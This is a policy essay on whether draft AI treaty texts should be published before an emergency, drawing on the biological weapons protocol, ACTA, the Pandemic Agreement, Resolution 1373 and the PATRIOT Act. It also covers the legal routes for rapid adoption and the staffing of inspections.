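The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Suppose a text that stays private until the emergency has a 0.2 chance of winning the consent of the states that matter. Publishing it corrects its errors and makes it familiar, which would raise the chance to 0.3 if nobody organised against it. Opposition provoked by publication then blocks a share b of those successful cases. Publication pays if:

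0.3 × (1 − b) > 0.2

This holds if b is below one third. In general, the break-even share b is 1 − p/q, where p is the chance of consent for a private text and q is the chance for a published one before accounting for opposition.

| Chance if private | Chance if published, before opposition | Share of successes that opposition must block to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 20% |
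| 0.2 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |

Only the opposition that publication causes belongs in b. A company that would have fought any AI treaty lowers the chance of consent whether or not it has read the draft.

The formula also assumes that every adopted text is equally good, but opponents often settle for weakening a text they cannot stop. If a published text achieves only 80% of what the private one would have, the break-even share in the main example falls from 33% to about 17%. If public comments instead make the text 20% better than the private one, the share rises to 44%.

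### The biological weapons protocol

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their working draft grew to 343 pages, full of square brackets around disputed wording. On March 30, 2001, their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, released a 218-page compromise text. It would have required governments to declare the facilities they could most easily turn to weapons work. According to NTI, an American security nonprofit, the text also provided for random visits to check those declarations and for investigations of suspected violations.

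The new Bush administration took no public position for almost four months, Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, suspected that Washington hoped China or Iran would reject the text first. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. A State Department official said a policy review had found 37 problems. An official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* said no other country at the talks opposed the text.

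The protocol's text appears to have given its main opponent, the United States, time to build a case, although the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) traces the American objections back to 1995. Mahley argued that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. He concluded that declarations would always be incomplete and that most visits would go to the countries least likely to cheat.

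Others disputed that the American position had been so consistent. Frontline's *Verification woes* cites an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, according to which the United States had accepted declarations, visits and investigations in 1998 and proposed random visits in early 2000. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have "embraced" the protocol. If she was right, the change of president mattered far more than the release of the text. Keeping the text secret could not have helped in any case, because the government that rejected the protocol had taken part in the talks from the start.

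Long negotiations also let opponents change a text by taking part in the talks. Borrie, a former arms control negotiator for New Zealand, writes in *The Limits of Modest Progress* that the United States helped weaken the verification provisions through its negotiating positions, then rejected them as too weak. He adds that China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan had also resisted strong checks.

*The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks would have deadlocked even if the United States had not walked away. Russia wanted each facility to be able to hold a set quantity of dangerous agents without suspicion, and it wanted to bar requests for investigations from using defectors' testimony. Iran, India, Pakistan and China drafted a section that would have abolished the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate their export controls. Developing countries proposed that visits to help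 laboratories take priority over visits to check them. Every delegation could hold out for its demands because the talks ran by consensus.

Ward's claim is hard to test because it is about something that never happened. Borrie agrees that the United States was not mainly to blame, but for a different reason. Borrie argues that the other states could have continued without it but chose not to, because many saw little value in a system that left out America's large biotechnology industry.

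### Drug companies and the US government

Many critics blamed the drug industry, which did influence the text. Companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. A badly handled visit by Russian inspectors to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994 had made them more wary, and they pressed for tight limits on what inspectors could see. NTI lists industry scepticism and disagreements between governments among the things that slowed the talks. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists recalled that chemical industry leaders had taken a constructive part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention.

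By 2000, however, the industry was looking for common ground. Its trade association, PhRMA, wrote a joint paper with the Federation. The paper, which is on the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's website, describes inspection rules that let a state take any measures it thought necessary to protect confidential information, provided it made every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

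Visits and declarations could also have drawn attention to the US government's secret work. Mahley told the other delegations that the United States had the largest biodefence programme of any participant, and therefore the most to lose. Six weeks after the rejection, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines.

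In the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies was the deciding factor in the government's rejection of the protocol. He would probably have denied it either way, but the industry's later conduct supports him. According to Boyd's *U.S. Attempts to Sink BWC Review Conference* (2002), a group of drug and biotechnology experts backed the rejection in September 2002 but called the government's alternatives "tepid" and asked for international standards, such as a treaty making biological weapons work a crime. An industry that had dictated the policy would hardly have complained that it was too weak. The government made the decision itself, though the companies had helped to weaken the inspection rules during the talks and had given officials one more argument for rejection.

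Inspections of AI data centres would face the same two objections, one from companies protecting model weights and the other from agencies running classified models. Drafters who negotiate only with the companies could satisfy them and still lose the government's support.

### Why the anthrax letters did not revive the protocol

The first anthrax letters were postmarked September 18, 2001, less than two months after the rejection. The attacks seemed to be the kind of shock that proponents of a prepared text have in mind. But in November, according to Energy Daily, US Under Secretary of State John Bolton told a conference of the convention's members that the attacks showed the treaty's limits and that the protocol's checks would have been ineffective.

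Bolton's argument had some merit, since the FBI later concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, and occasional visits would probably not have stopped him. A government that has already argued against a text can treat a crisis as proof that it was right, especially if the crisis differs from the one the drafters imagined.

The United States also tried secrecy that year. In July, Mahley refused to describe its alternatives to the protocol, partly on the grounds that somebody might kill a good idea "because it looks like it is made in the United States". The United States briefed its allies, then formally presented a package on November 19, while the anthrax case was still in the news. The proposals included national laws against biological weapons work, easier extradition and a wider role for the UN in investigating suspicious outbreaks, but none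 of them would have been legally binding.

Brugger reports in *U.S. Presents Alternatives to BWC Protocol at Review Conference* that many countries wanted time to study the U.S. package. A source in Geneva told him that such proposals were hard to agree on at a short conference. Withholding the proposals had protected them from early attack, but it also meant that delegates first saw them during the crisis window. The case is an imperfect test because most delegations still wanted a binding agreement and were angry about the one they had lost.

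On the last day, Bolton demanded that the conference end the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. The Arms Control Association reported that a European official called the demand "sabotage". The conference broke off for a year, and when it resumed, states agreed to little more than annual meetings.

### The Emergency Platform

In March 2023 Guterres proposed agreeing on crisis procedures in advance without a treaty. The General Assembly would give him standing authority to set up an "Emergency Platform" automatically when a large enough shock hit many countries at once. The Platform would bring governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others together for a limited time and hold them to commitments to help. His examples included pandemics, major cyberattacks and unforeseen events, so a serious AI emergency would probably have qualified.

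Member states considered the plan while they negotiated the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration that they adopted in September 2024.

| Stage | What the text provided |
|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Standing authority for the Secretary-General to convene a Platform automatically |
| Drafts of the Pact, 2024 | A request that he write procedures for convening "emergency platforms", in consultation with member states |
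| Final Pact, September 2024 | A request that he "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within his existing authority |

The final text no longer included the name "Emergency Platform" or the automatic trigger. It stresses sovereignty and national consent, and it specifies that an armed conflict does not by itself count as a global shock.

Much of the resistance came from developing countries in the G77, and from others wary of giving the Secretary-General more power. They wanted member states to decide in each case, and some feared that he would intrude on the work of the Security Council. Conservative commentators in the United States described the plan as a UN bid for emergency powers. On the day of adoption, Russia and six other countries proposed an amendment stating that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the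 Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. The amendment concerned the whole Pact, and by then negotiators had removed the strongest parts of the Platform.

The plan was public for eighteen months before the decision, which gave its critics plenty of time to oppose it. But Guterres could not have obtained standing authority from the General Assembly without telling its members what that authority was. They objected to somebody else declaring the emergency, and careful timing would not have changed that.

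Uncertainty also worked against the plan. A government that doesn't know who will need help in the next disaster has a reason to accept a general duty to assist, but it also has a reason to withhold a new power if it can't tell how an official will use it. An AI text is therefore more likely to survive early publication if it mostly contains duties that states owe one another than if it lets a director-general suspend training runs.

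The loss is smaller than it looks, because the Secretary-General can still invite people to a meeting. Guterres had no standing authority to set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance, but he did so in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. A Secretary-General could do the same after an AI disaster, but could not make anyone keep promises to help.

### Sovereignty campaigns against the Pandemic Agreement

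The WHO Pandemic Agreement drew louder opposition. Negotiators published successive drafts from early 2023, and opponents in many countries claimed that the WHO would be able to order lockdowns and compulsory vaccination, though no draft gave it that power. In May 2024 all 49 Republican US senators urged President Biden to withdraw his support, and in January 2025 President Trump took the United States out of the talks.

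Because the campaign was public, negotiators were able to respond by adding a clause stating that nothing in the agreement lets the WHO change national laws or impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. In May 2025, 124 countries voted for the agreement in committee, none voted against and 11 abstained. Slovakia, whose government had taken up some of the critics' arguments, had insisted on the vote.

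The campaign is part of the reason the agreement lacks one very important member, but the text is weak for other reasons. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that its guidance on fair access to vaccines and on lasting finance is non-binding or missing. Those gaps mainly reflect a dispute between richer and poorer countries over who pays and who gets vaccines, which would have arisen in closed negotiations too. An AI treaty with an international inspectorate would probably face similar claims about world government, and could include a plain clause from the first draft on what the inspectors may not do.

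### ACTA and the cost of secrecy

Negotiators of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) tried to avoid early opposition by keeping their drafts private. From 2007, a group of mostly rich economies, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, worked outside the usual international bodies on stricter enforcement of trademarks and copyright. In 2009 the US government refused a request for the documents, citing national security.

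A discussion paper leaked in May 2008, followed by drafts suggesting that internet providers might have to cut off customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. In March 2010 the European Parliament voted 663 to 13 to demand more openness, and the negotiators released an official draft the next month. They finished the text later that year without the most controversial internet provisions.

The agreement failed despite the milder text. When the EU and 22 of its member states signed it in January 2012, tens of thousands of people protested in Poland and elsewhere, some of them against provisions that had already been removed. The member of the European Parliament responsible for the file resigned in protest, calling the process a "masquerade". On July 4, 2012, the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, and it never entered into force anywhere.

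Secrecy was only one reason for ACTA's defeat. The final text had been public for more than a year by the time of the largest protests, and many opponents disliked what remained in it. An American campaign had also just defeated two bills against internet piracy in January 2012, which showed people that protest could work. But because the public first learned about ACTA from leaks, its supporters found it hard to persuade people that the worst provisions had been removed.

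The risk of a leak raises the break-even point. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a private draft has an even chance of leaking, and that a leak cuts the chance of consent from 0.2 to 0.1. The average chance for a private text is then 0.15, and publication is the worse choice only if opposition blocks more than half of the successes, rather than more than a third.

The ACTA negotiators could also finish their text in private because parliaments could then take as long as they liked to examine it. An AI emergency might not allow that time. Legislators who first see a secret AI treaty during a crisis may approve it out of fear, but they could repudiate it just as quickly once the fear has passed.

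### Companies are already preparing

Much of the opposition that publishing a draft AI treaty might provoke already exists. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately rehearsing how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi's outlet, Axios, that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

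The companies' planners assume that Democrats would then try to shut AI down quickly. They think this would be difficult because many members of Congress do not understand the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI investment, and people can already download powerful models that no government could recall. The companies are preparing mainly by briefing members of Congress. Executives know that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. OpenAI said that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

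These companies are already preparing without a treaty text, so keeping a draft secret would barely reduce their preparation time. It would, however, leave smaller countries and citizens' groups with no text to work on. Curi describes planning for American law, but the same briefings could affect any US treaty, which the Senate would have to approve. It is unclear whether the companies would use their influence to weaken or improve rules after a disaster.

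Technology companies' past lobbying gives some reason to suspect that they would oppose a known text. Wilkinson and colleagues note that companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency requirements, limits on capabilities and verification. They cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

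California's AI legislation is a small test of what happens to a published text. In February 2024, a state senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Opposition defeated the stronger bill, but the debate had made the subject familiar, and a weaker version became law without a disaster to prompt it.

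Company leaders have recently begun to ask for rules themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by mid-September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight. Altman and Amodei then asked the UN Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, and in November OpenAI's leaders proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

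The strongest opposition that autumn came from the White House. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and, at the UN, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. As with the biological weapons protocol, satisfying the industry would not be enough to overcome the opposition.

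A company would find it awkward to oppose a text that matches its own public requests, even if those requests were insincere. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that executives talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from the harm their products already do, which may be true of some of them. Drafters could ask each company whether it supports specific articles and publish the answers. A company that supports incident reporting in principle but objects to every deadline would then have to explain its objections before the emergency.

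Critics of arms control can also oppose a treaty without seeing a draft. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argued in July that China wants international AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys. Opponents could say this about any wording. If a text is published, supporters can at least answer by pointing to specific inspections in it, and critics can show where those inspections would fail.

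The most ambitious AI text, the draft by Scher and colleagues, has been public for a year. It has drawn many objections from researchers but no well-known campaign against it by companies or governments. This is weak evidence that publication is safe, because nobody spends much money fighting a text that has no prospect of adoption. The IAEA's nuclear accident guidelines, which were public before Chernobyl, also provoked little resistance, but they were not binding. Opposition is likely to grow when a government sponsors a text, even if its drafters have kept the wording quiet.

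### Publish everything, some of it or nothing

Drafters have three main options, and could choose differently for different modules.

| | Full publication | Private circulation among governments | Outline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see | Every article and number | Nothing, unless it leaks | Aims, main duties and institutions |
| Who can find errors | Anyone | Officials and the experts they consult | Anyone, for the design; officials, for the wording |
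| Who can organise against it | Everyone affected | Governments, and companies with good contacts | Everyone affected, but with fewer details to attack |
| Main danger | Early campaigns and evasion | A leak, or a hostile parliament | Rumours about the missing details |
| What it suits best | Incident reports, contact points, assistance | Negotiating positions and sensitive verification methods | Limits on training and chips |

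Private circulation is close to the practice that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, in which finished drafts sit in government offices until politics changes. It lets officials discuss a compromise without defending it in public. But the text becomes harder to keep secret as more governments receive it. A draft that only the US and Chinese governments have seen might stay private for years, while one sent to 100 governments for comment will not. Keeping the group small protects the secret but gives everyone else who would later have to live with the rules no say in the draft.

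Publishing only an outline gives opponents less to attack, but it also loses most of the benefit of outside checking, because nobody can test a definition of "AI chip" without reading it. The Pandemic Agreement suggests that people will invent alarming details even when they can read the real ones, and an outline would make those claims harder to refute.

An incident protocol should be published in full. It places little burden on any one company, its duties are mutual, and engineers outside government could improve the trigger and the list of facts. Publication might also lead states to adopt the agreement before any disaster, which would be better than having a text ready for one.

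Publishing limits on training and chips in advance requires more caution. Drafters could publish the duties, the purpose of each threshold and the method for calculating it, but leave the number blank until adoption. Little would be lost, because a number set early would soon be out of date. To discourage hoarding, the text could require chip makers to hand over several years of past sales records, which would reveal early purchases. Governments could keep secret their fallback positions and any verification methods that depend on intelligence sources. They should still publish every binding duty before legislators vote, even if the emergency leaves only a few days to read the text.

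## How a prepared text becomes law during a crisis

The legal route that governments choose determines how long legislators have to read a text and whether they vote on it at all. The table lists six routes, roughly in order of how soon a text can take effect under each once governments agree on the wording.

| Route | Who must consent | How long it has taken | Whom it binds | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
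| Matching national orders with a joint declaration | Each government, within its powers at home | Eight days between the American and Soviet announcements of 1991 | People and companies under each government | Courts can block an order, and a new leader can revoke it |
| Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Nine of the Council's 15 members, with no permanent member voting against | 17 days after September 11, 2001 | All 193 UN members | A veto by the United States, China, Russia, France or the UK |
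| Executive agreement | The US president, sometimes with a simple majority in both houses of Congress; other countries follow their own rules | Eight months from the Cuban missile crisis to the 1963 hotline agreement | The countries that sign | The president's legal powers |
| Provisional application | Each state that agrees to it | The day Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 | The states that agree | A state can end it by giving notice |
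| Protocol to an existing convention | Each state that joins, which for the United States usually means two-thirds of the senators present | 15 months from adoption to entry into force for the Montreal Protocol | The states that join | It needs a suitable parent convention |
| New treaty | As for a protocol | 66 days from signature to entry into force for the 1963 test ban; the 1996 test ban is still waiting | The states that join | 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote |

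### From national orders to new treaties

Governments act fastest when each issues orders under its own law. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow made American officials worry about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On September 27 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases, and President Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The cuts needed no ratification, but nobody verified them, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its cuts.

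The United States and China also announced their AI incident line through separate statements. Stopping a training run would require more domestic legal power than setting up that line, and an American president might lack it. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Orders are also easy to undo, as when President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Drafters using this route should prepare a pair of national orders alongside the treaty, each written by lawyers who know that country's statutes.

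An executive agreement binds the United States internationally without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was set up by executive agreement, and an AI incident line could be too. A limit on AI training might also need approval from Congress, because US arms control law bars the government from limiting the armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. A training limit that covered military models could well do that. Congress can approve an agreement containing such a limit by simple majority, as it did for the 1972 limits on nuclear missiles about four months after President Nixon signed them.

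Provisional application is most useful when a treaty already exists. On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. On September 14, the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day and promised to apply it immediately instead of waiting the usual thirty days. Inspectors reached Damascus 41 days after the attack, on October 1. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions also let states apply them provisionally. In practice, an American president can provisionally apply only what existing law allows.

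Protocols take longer, especially when they involve inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA. The agency had a clear failure to correct, an experienced staff and a board that could act, but it still took until May 1997 to approve a model protocol giving inspectors wider access. The United States did not bring its own version into force until 2009.

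Countries can sometimes negotiate a new treaty quickly. In 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They used much of a draft that the United States and Britain had put forward in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. They left out a ban on underground tests, which would have required inspections. The US Senate approved the treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

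The Senate can also move quickly on a treaty it has neglected. The United States signed a convention against terrorist bombings in January 1998, but the president did not send it to the Senate until September 1999, according to *Senate Executive Report 107-2*. The Senate approved it in December 2001, twelve weeks after the September 11 attacks. Without a crisis, the vote can be close. American industry supported the Kigali Amendment, but the Senate consented to it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, only five more than it needed.

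### Resolution 1373

The Security Council's response to September 11 shows how quickly international law can change. The Council met at 10:50 p.m. on September 28, 2001, adopted Resolution 1373 unanimously and adjourned at 10:53, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Members had already settled the wording in private. The resolution issued orders on terrorist financing, set up a committee of all 15 Council members and called on governments to report to it within 90 days.

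Stromseth points out in *An Imperial Security Council?* (2003) that the Council could move this fast partly because it drew on several existing legal instruments, including the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. France had proposed that convention in 1998. It entered into force on April 10, 2002, when 26 states had ratified it, 22 of them after the attacks, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on Suppression of Financing of Terrorism Comes into Force* (2002). The Council bound all 189 UN members of the time within 17 days of the attacks, while the convention took almost seven months from the attacks to enter into force and bound 26 states.

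But the Council left out a part of the convention it needed, the definition of the acts whose financing was banned, such as killing civilians to intimidate a population. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, so each government could write its own definition. Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor, gives examples in the Institute for Advanced Study's *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law*. Vietnam's definition included people who "oppose the people's administration" and harm officials or citizens, while Brunei's could cover someone who "counsels disobedience to the law". The Associated Press later counted more than 35,000 terrorism convictions in 66 countries in the decade after the attacks. More than half were in Turkey and China, where the authorities mainly pursued Kurds and Uighurs.

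Negotiators rushing to agree on AI rules could make the same mistake. If the Council ordered every state to suppress "dangerous AI" without defining it, some governments would use the order against software that helps dissidents avoid surveillance. Drafters who divide a text into modules should put the definitions in the same module as the duties that depend on them.

Critics also objected that the Council was legislating for everyone. It had previously used its Chapter VII powers against particular countries or in particular conflicts, while this resolution applied to all states and had no end date. Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, quotes Costa Rica's representative as saying that the Council had made law for the rest of the international community for the first time in history. States can normally refuse a treaty or object to a new custom. Marschik (2005),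 in *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, argues that Council legislation overrides this freedom and the principle that states make law as equals.

The usual defence of lawmaking by the UN Security Council is that terrorism was urgent and treaties take too long. At a 2004 panel discussion, the international lawyer Thomas Franck drew a comparison with the Law of the Sea Convention, which states negotiated for twelve years. *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, Chesterman's (2006) report on that discussion, concludes that the Council's virtues as a police officer are "precisely its vices as a legislator". The Council faces few formal checks. The General Assembly can censure it, ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion or withhold money, and states can ignore a resolution they consider illegitimate.

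By January 2003, according to Stromseth, all but 13 of the 191 UN members had reported to the Counter-Terrorism Committee under Resolution 1373, and 24 states had ratified all twelve counter-terrorism conventions, up from two before the September 11 attacks. But Stromseth warned that passing laws would not by itself give states the capacity to enforce them, and the committee had no money of its own to help governments that lacked police, border guards or financial investigators.

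The resolution is a weak precedent for limits on AI training because it required so little of the permanent members. Russia and China were fighting groups at home that they called terrorists. In April 2004 the Council legislated again with Resolution 1540, which ordered states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. It did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals, yet it took about seven months to negotiate and, as Marschik notes, provoked much stronger reactions than the earlier resolution. A training limit would mainly affect American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto it. The Council is more likely to agree on duties to restrain third parties, such as stopping criminals from stealing model weights or using AI to make a pathogen.

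### Which crises let a text through

Wilkinson and colleagues derive their conditions for a productive crisis from three cases. The 2008 financial crisis destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset value and froze credit in all the major economies at once. WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in about 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of the full toll start at 19 million.

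| Condition | 2008 financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes, specialists understood how bank failures spread | Yes, a known flaw that Microsoft had already fixed | No, governments disputed where the virus came from |
| Harm shared by the major powers | Yes | Widespread, though uneven | Yes, but governments blamed one another |
| Trusted expertise | Yes, central banks and finance ministries | Yes, in the UK the new National Cyber Security Centre | No, scientific advice became a political issue |
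| Existing institutions | Yes | At home, but not internationally | The WHO, which could not enforce anything |
| Result | New bank rules and the Financial Stability Board | National reforms and clearer norms, but few international measures | Few lasting international arrangements |

The 2008 financial crisis is the best case for the Chatham House argument, though it did not produce a treaty. Leaders of the G20 countries met two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009. The Basel III rules, which called for banks to hold more capital, followed in 2010. Neither was legally binding, and governments put the rules into effect through national law. This process is closest to the first route in the table of legal routes. It suggests that technical bodies might respond to an AI crisis by agreeing on shared standards well before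 diplomats could finish a treaty.

Three cases are too few to show which conditions matter. A crisis can meet or fail each of the four conditions, which gives sixteen possible combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. Only the financial crisis met all four conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues also drew the conditions from these same cases, so the cases can't be used to test them.

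Chernobyl and September 11 are better tests, and neither meets the condition of shared harm. The reactor accident hurt the Soviet Union most and the United States hardly at all, and the 2001 attacks struck one major power, yet both events led to binding rules within months. COVID-19 hurt every major power and led to much less. Governments seem to need a rule that each can accept more than they need to have suffered equally. The evidence better supports the condition that institutions already exist, since both quick responses came from bodies that could adopt binding texts themselves.

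### When Washington and Beijing dispute the cause

Suppose an AI agent spreads through payment systems and stops card transactions in the United States and China. Investigators find that a Chinese company released the underlying model, that someone unidentified modified it, and that it first ran on rented American servers. Washington blames the release, and Beijing blames the server company.

Trusted expertise would probably fail next. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that allies prepare to jointly name the culprit, as Britain and the EU have done with Russian cyberattacks. That could help allied governments explain the crisis at home, but China would have little reason to accept a finding from a group that excluded it.

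The same dispute could end an international inquiry. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In 2017, after the team had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

A prepared text should separate stopping the harm from deciding who caused it. The duties to shut down copies of the AI agent, warn other countries and preserve computer logs can apply to both governments without either admitting fault. A separate module could send the question of cause to engineers whom both sides had named before the crisis, and decisions on liability and punishment could wait for their report.

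With the cause in dispute, a Council resolution would probably fail, and the Senate would be unlikely to approve a treaty with a country that many Americans held responsible. The two presidents could still issue matching national orders, each telling the public that he was protecting the country from the other side's mistake. The 1991 nuclear cuts worked without a shared account of what had gone wrong, although US-Soviet relations were much better then than US-China relations are today. Two orders might contain the agent, but they would not cover other countries or give either side a way to verify the other's compliance.

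### Old wishes under a new heading

A ready text can also pass too easily. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congressional leaders scheduled a vote before members could get copies, according to *The Patriot Act*, a chapter by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed much of the law. Dick Armey, the Republican House majority leader, wanted separate votes on the measures, but the other leaders overruled him, and the administration got a single vote on whether to support the president.

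Some of the USA PATRIOT Act's contents predated the September 11 attacks. The Act let federal agents in any criminal investigation search a home secretly and tell the owner later. Congress had dropped a similar power from a 1999 methamphetamine bill after protests. In fiscal year 2013, investigators requested about 11,000 of these delayed-notice warrants, only 51 of them for terrorism cases. Much of the Act's section on money laundering came from a Senate bill introduced a month before the attacks. Reusing that bill was more defensible, because terrorists do move money through foreign banks.

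Every prepared AI text will consist of old proposals, which does not make them bad. Legislators need to ask whether each provision would have prevented or reduced the harm that just occurred. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a duty to report incidents would pass that test. A ban on publishing model weights might pass if the attackers had used a published model. A licensing rule that large companies had wanted for years, because small competitors could not afford it, probably would not. Modules let governments vote on such measures separately, as Armey had asked. But packages often hold a coalition together, and a country that accepts inspections in return for access to chips will not want a separate vote on the chips.

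Expiry dates are the best-known safeguard. More than a dozen of the Act's surveillance provisions were to lapse on December 31, 2005, unless Congress renewed them (Edgar, 2005, *Memo to Interested Persons Outlining What Congress Should Do*). The ACLU, the civil liberties group where Edgar worked, credited the deadline with prompting Congress to take a second look. The secret searches had no expiry date, even though they had the least to do with the emergency.

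Congress's review of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions changed less than supporters of the review had hoped. Congress postponed the deadline to March 2006, then made most of the provisions permanent and extended the rest several times. Some lapsed briefly in 2015 before Congress restored them through 2019, according to Middle Tennessee State University, and the last three expired in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the September 11 attacks. By then agencies had built their work around these powers, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for removing one before the next attack.

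An AI treaty with an expiry date would also need rules for what happens afterwards to chips that inspectors had locked away and company secrets they had already seen. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* describes a similar rule, under which the act's expiring powers would have continued for investigations begun before the deadline. A short term also discourages investment, because a chip maker is unlikely to redesign its products to allow monitoring if the requirement may disappear in two years.

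A UN Security Council resolution without an end date is hard to repeal, because repeal takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A single permanent member could therefore keep an emergency AI rule in force indefinitely, even if every other UN member wanted it to end. If the resolution has an expiry date, any permanent member could end the rule by vetoing its renewal. Expiry is the safer default for severe restrictions on AI, since governments that still wanted the rule could continue it by treaty or national law.

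Compulsory review only helps if the reviewers can find out how officials have used a power. The PATRIOT Act let investigators demand records and forbade recipients from discussing the demands, so Congress had trouble judging whether abuses had occurred. A review clause in an AI treaty should require the inspectorate to publish how many inspections it made, how many training runs it stopped and how often it was wrong. Some of this information would help cheats learn where inspectors look, so the details might have to go to a smaller group of governments.

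Franck suggested requiring the Security Council to consult before it adopts any rule of general application. Regional groups could speak for their members to save time. Rosand (2004), in *The Security Council As "Global Legislator"*, defends the Council's power to legislate but wants safeguards each time, because the rules depend on states' cooperation. Even two days of consultation in September 2001 might have revealed that the resolution did not define terrorism, and the delay would have mattered little because governments needed months to change their laws anyway.

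### What a text cannot supply

A government can adopt a treaty in a day, but training inspectors takes longer. Syria's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 is an encouraging precedent only because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had employed inspectors and run laboratories since 1997. No comparable body exists for AI.

A treaty that kept two inspectors in each of 200 large data centres at all times would need roughly 2,000 inspectors (200 × 2 × 5), because covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people after leave and travel. The IAEA covers the world's civilian nuclear sites with a few hundred. Cameras would reduce the number once both sides trusted them. The inspectors would also have to understand AI hardware, and the companies they inspected could pay them far more.

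Another problem is that nobody can fully reconstruct chip records afterwards. Scher and Thiergart explain that tracking chips means locating them all at one moment and then watching for any that move. They think inspectors with access to data centres could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once. This would let inspectors check the buildings a country has declared, but to find out whether it has declared them all, they need to know how many chips it made or bought in earlier years. Chip makers and customs offices could start keeping those records in a common format now, without a treaty.

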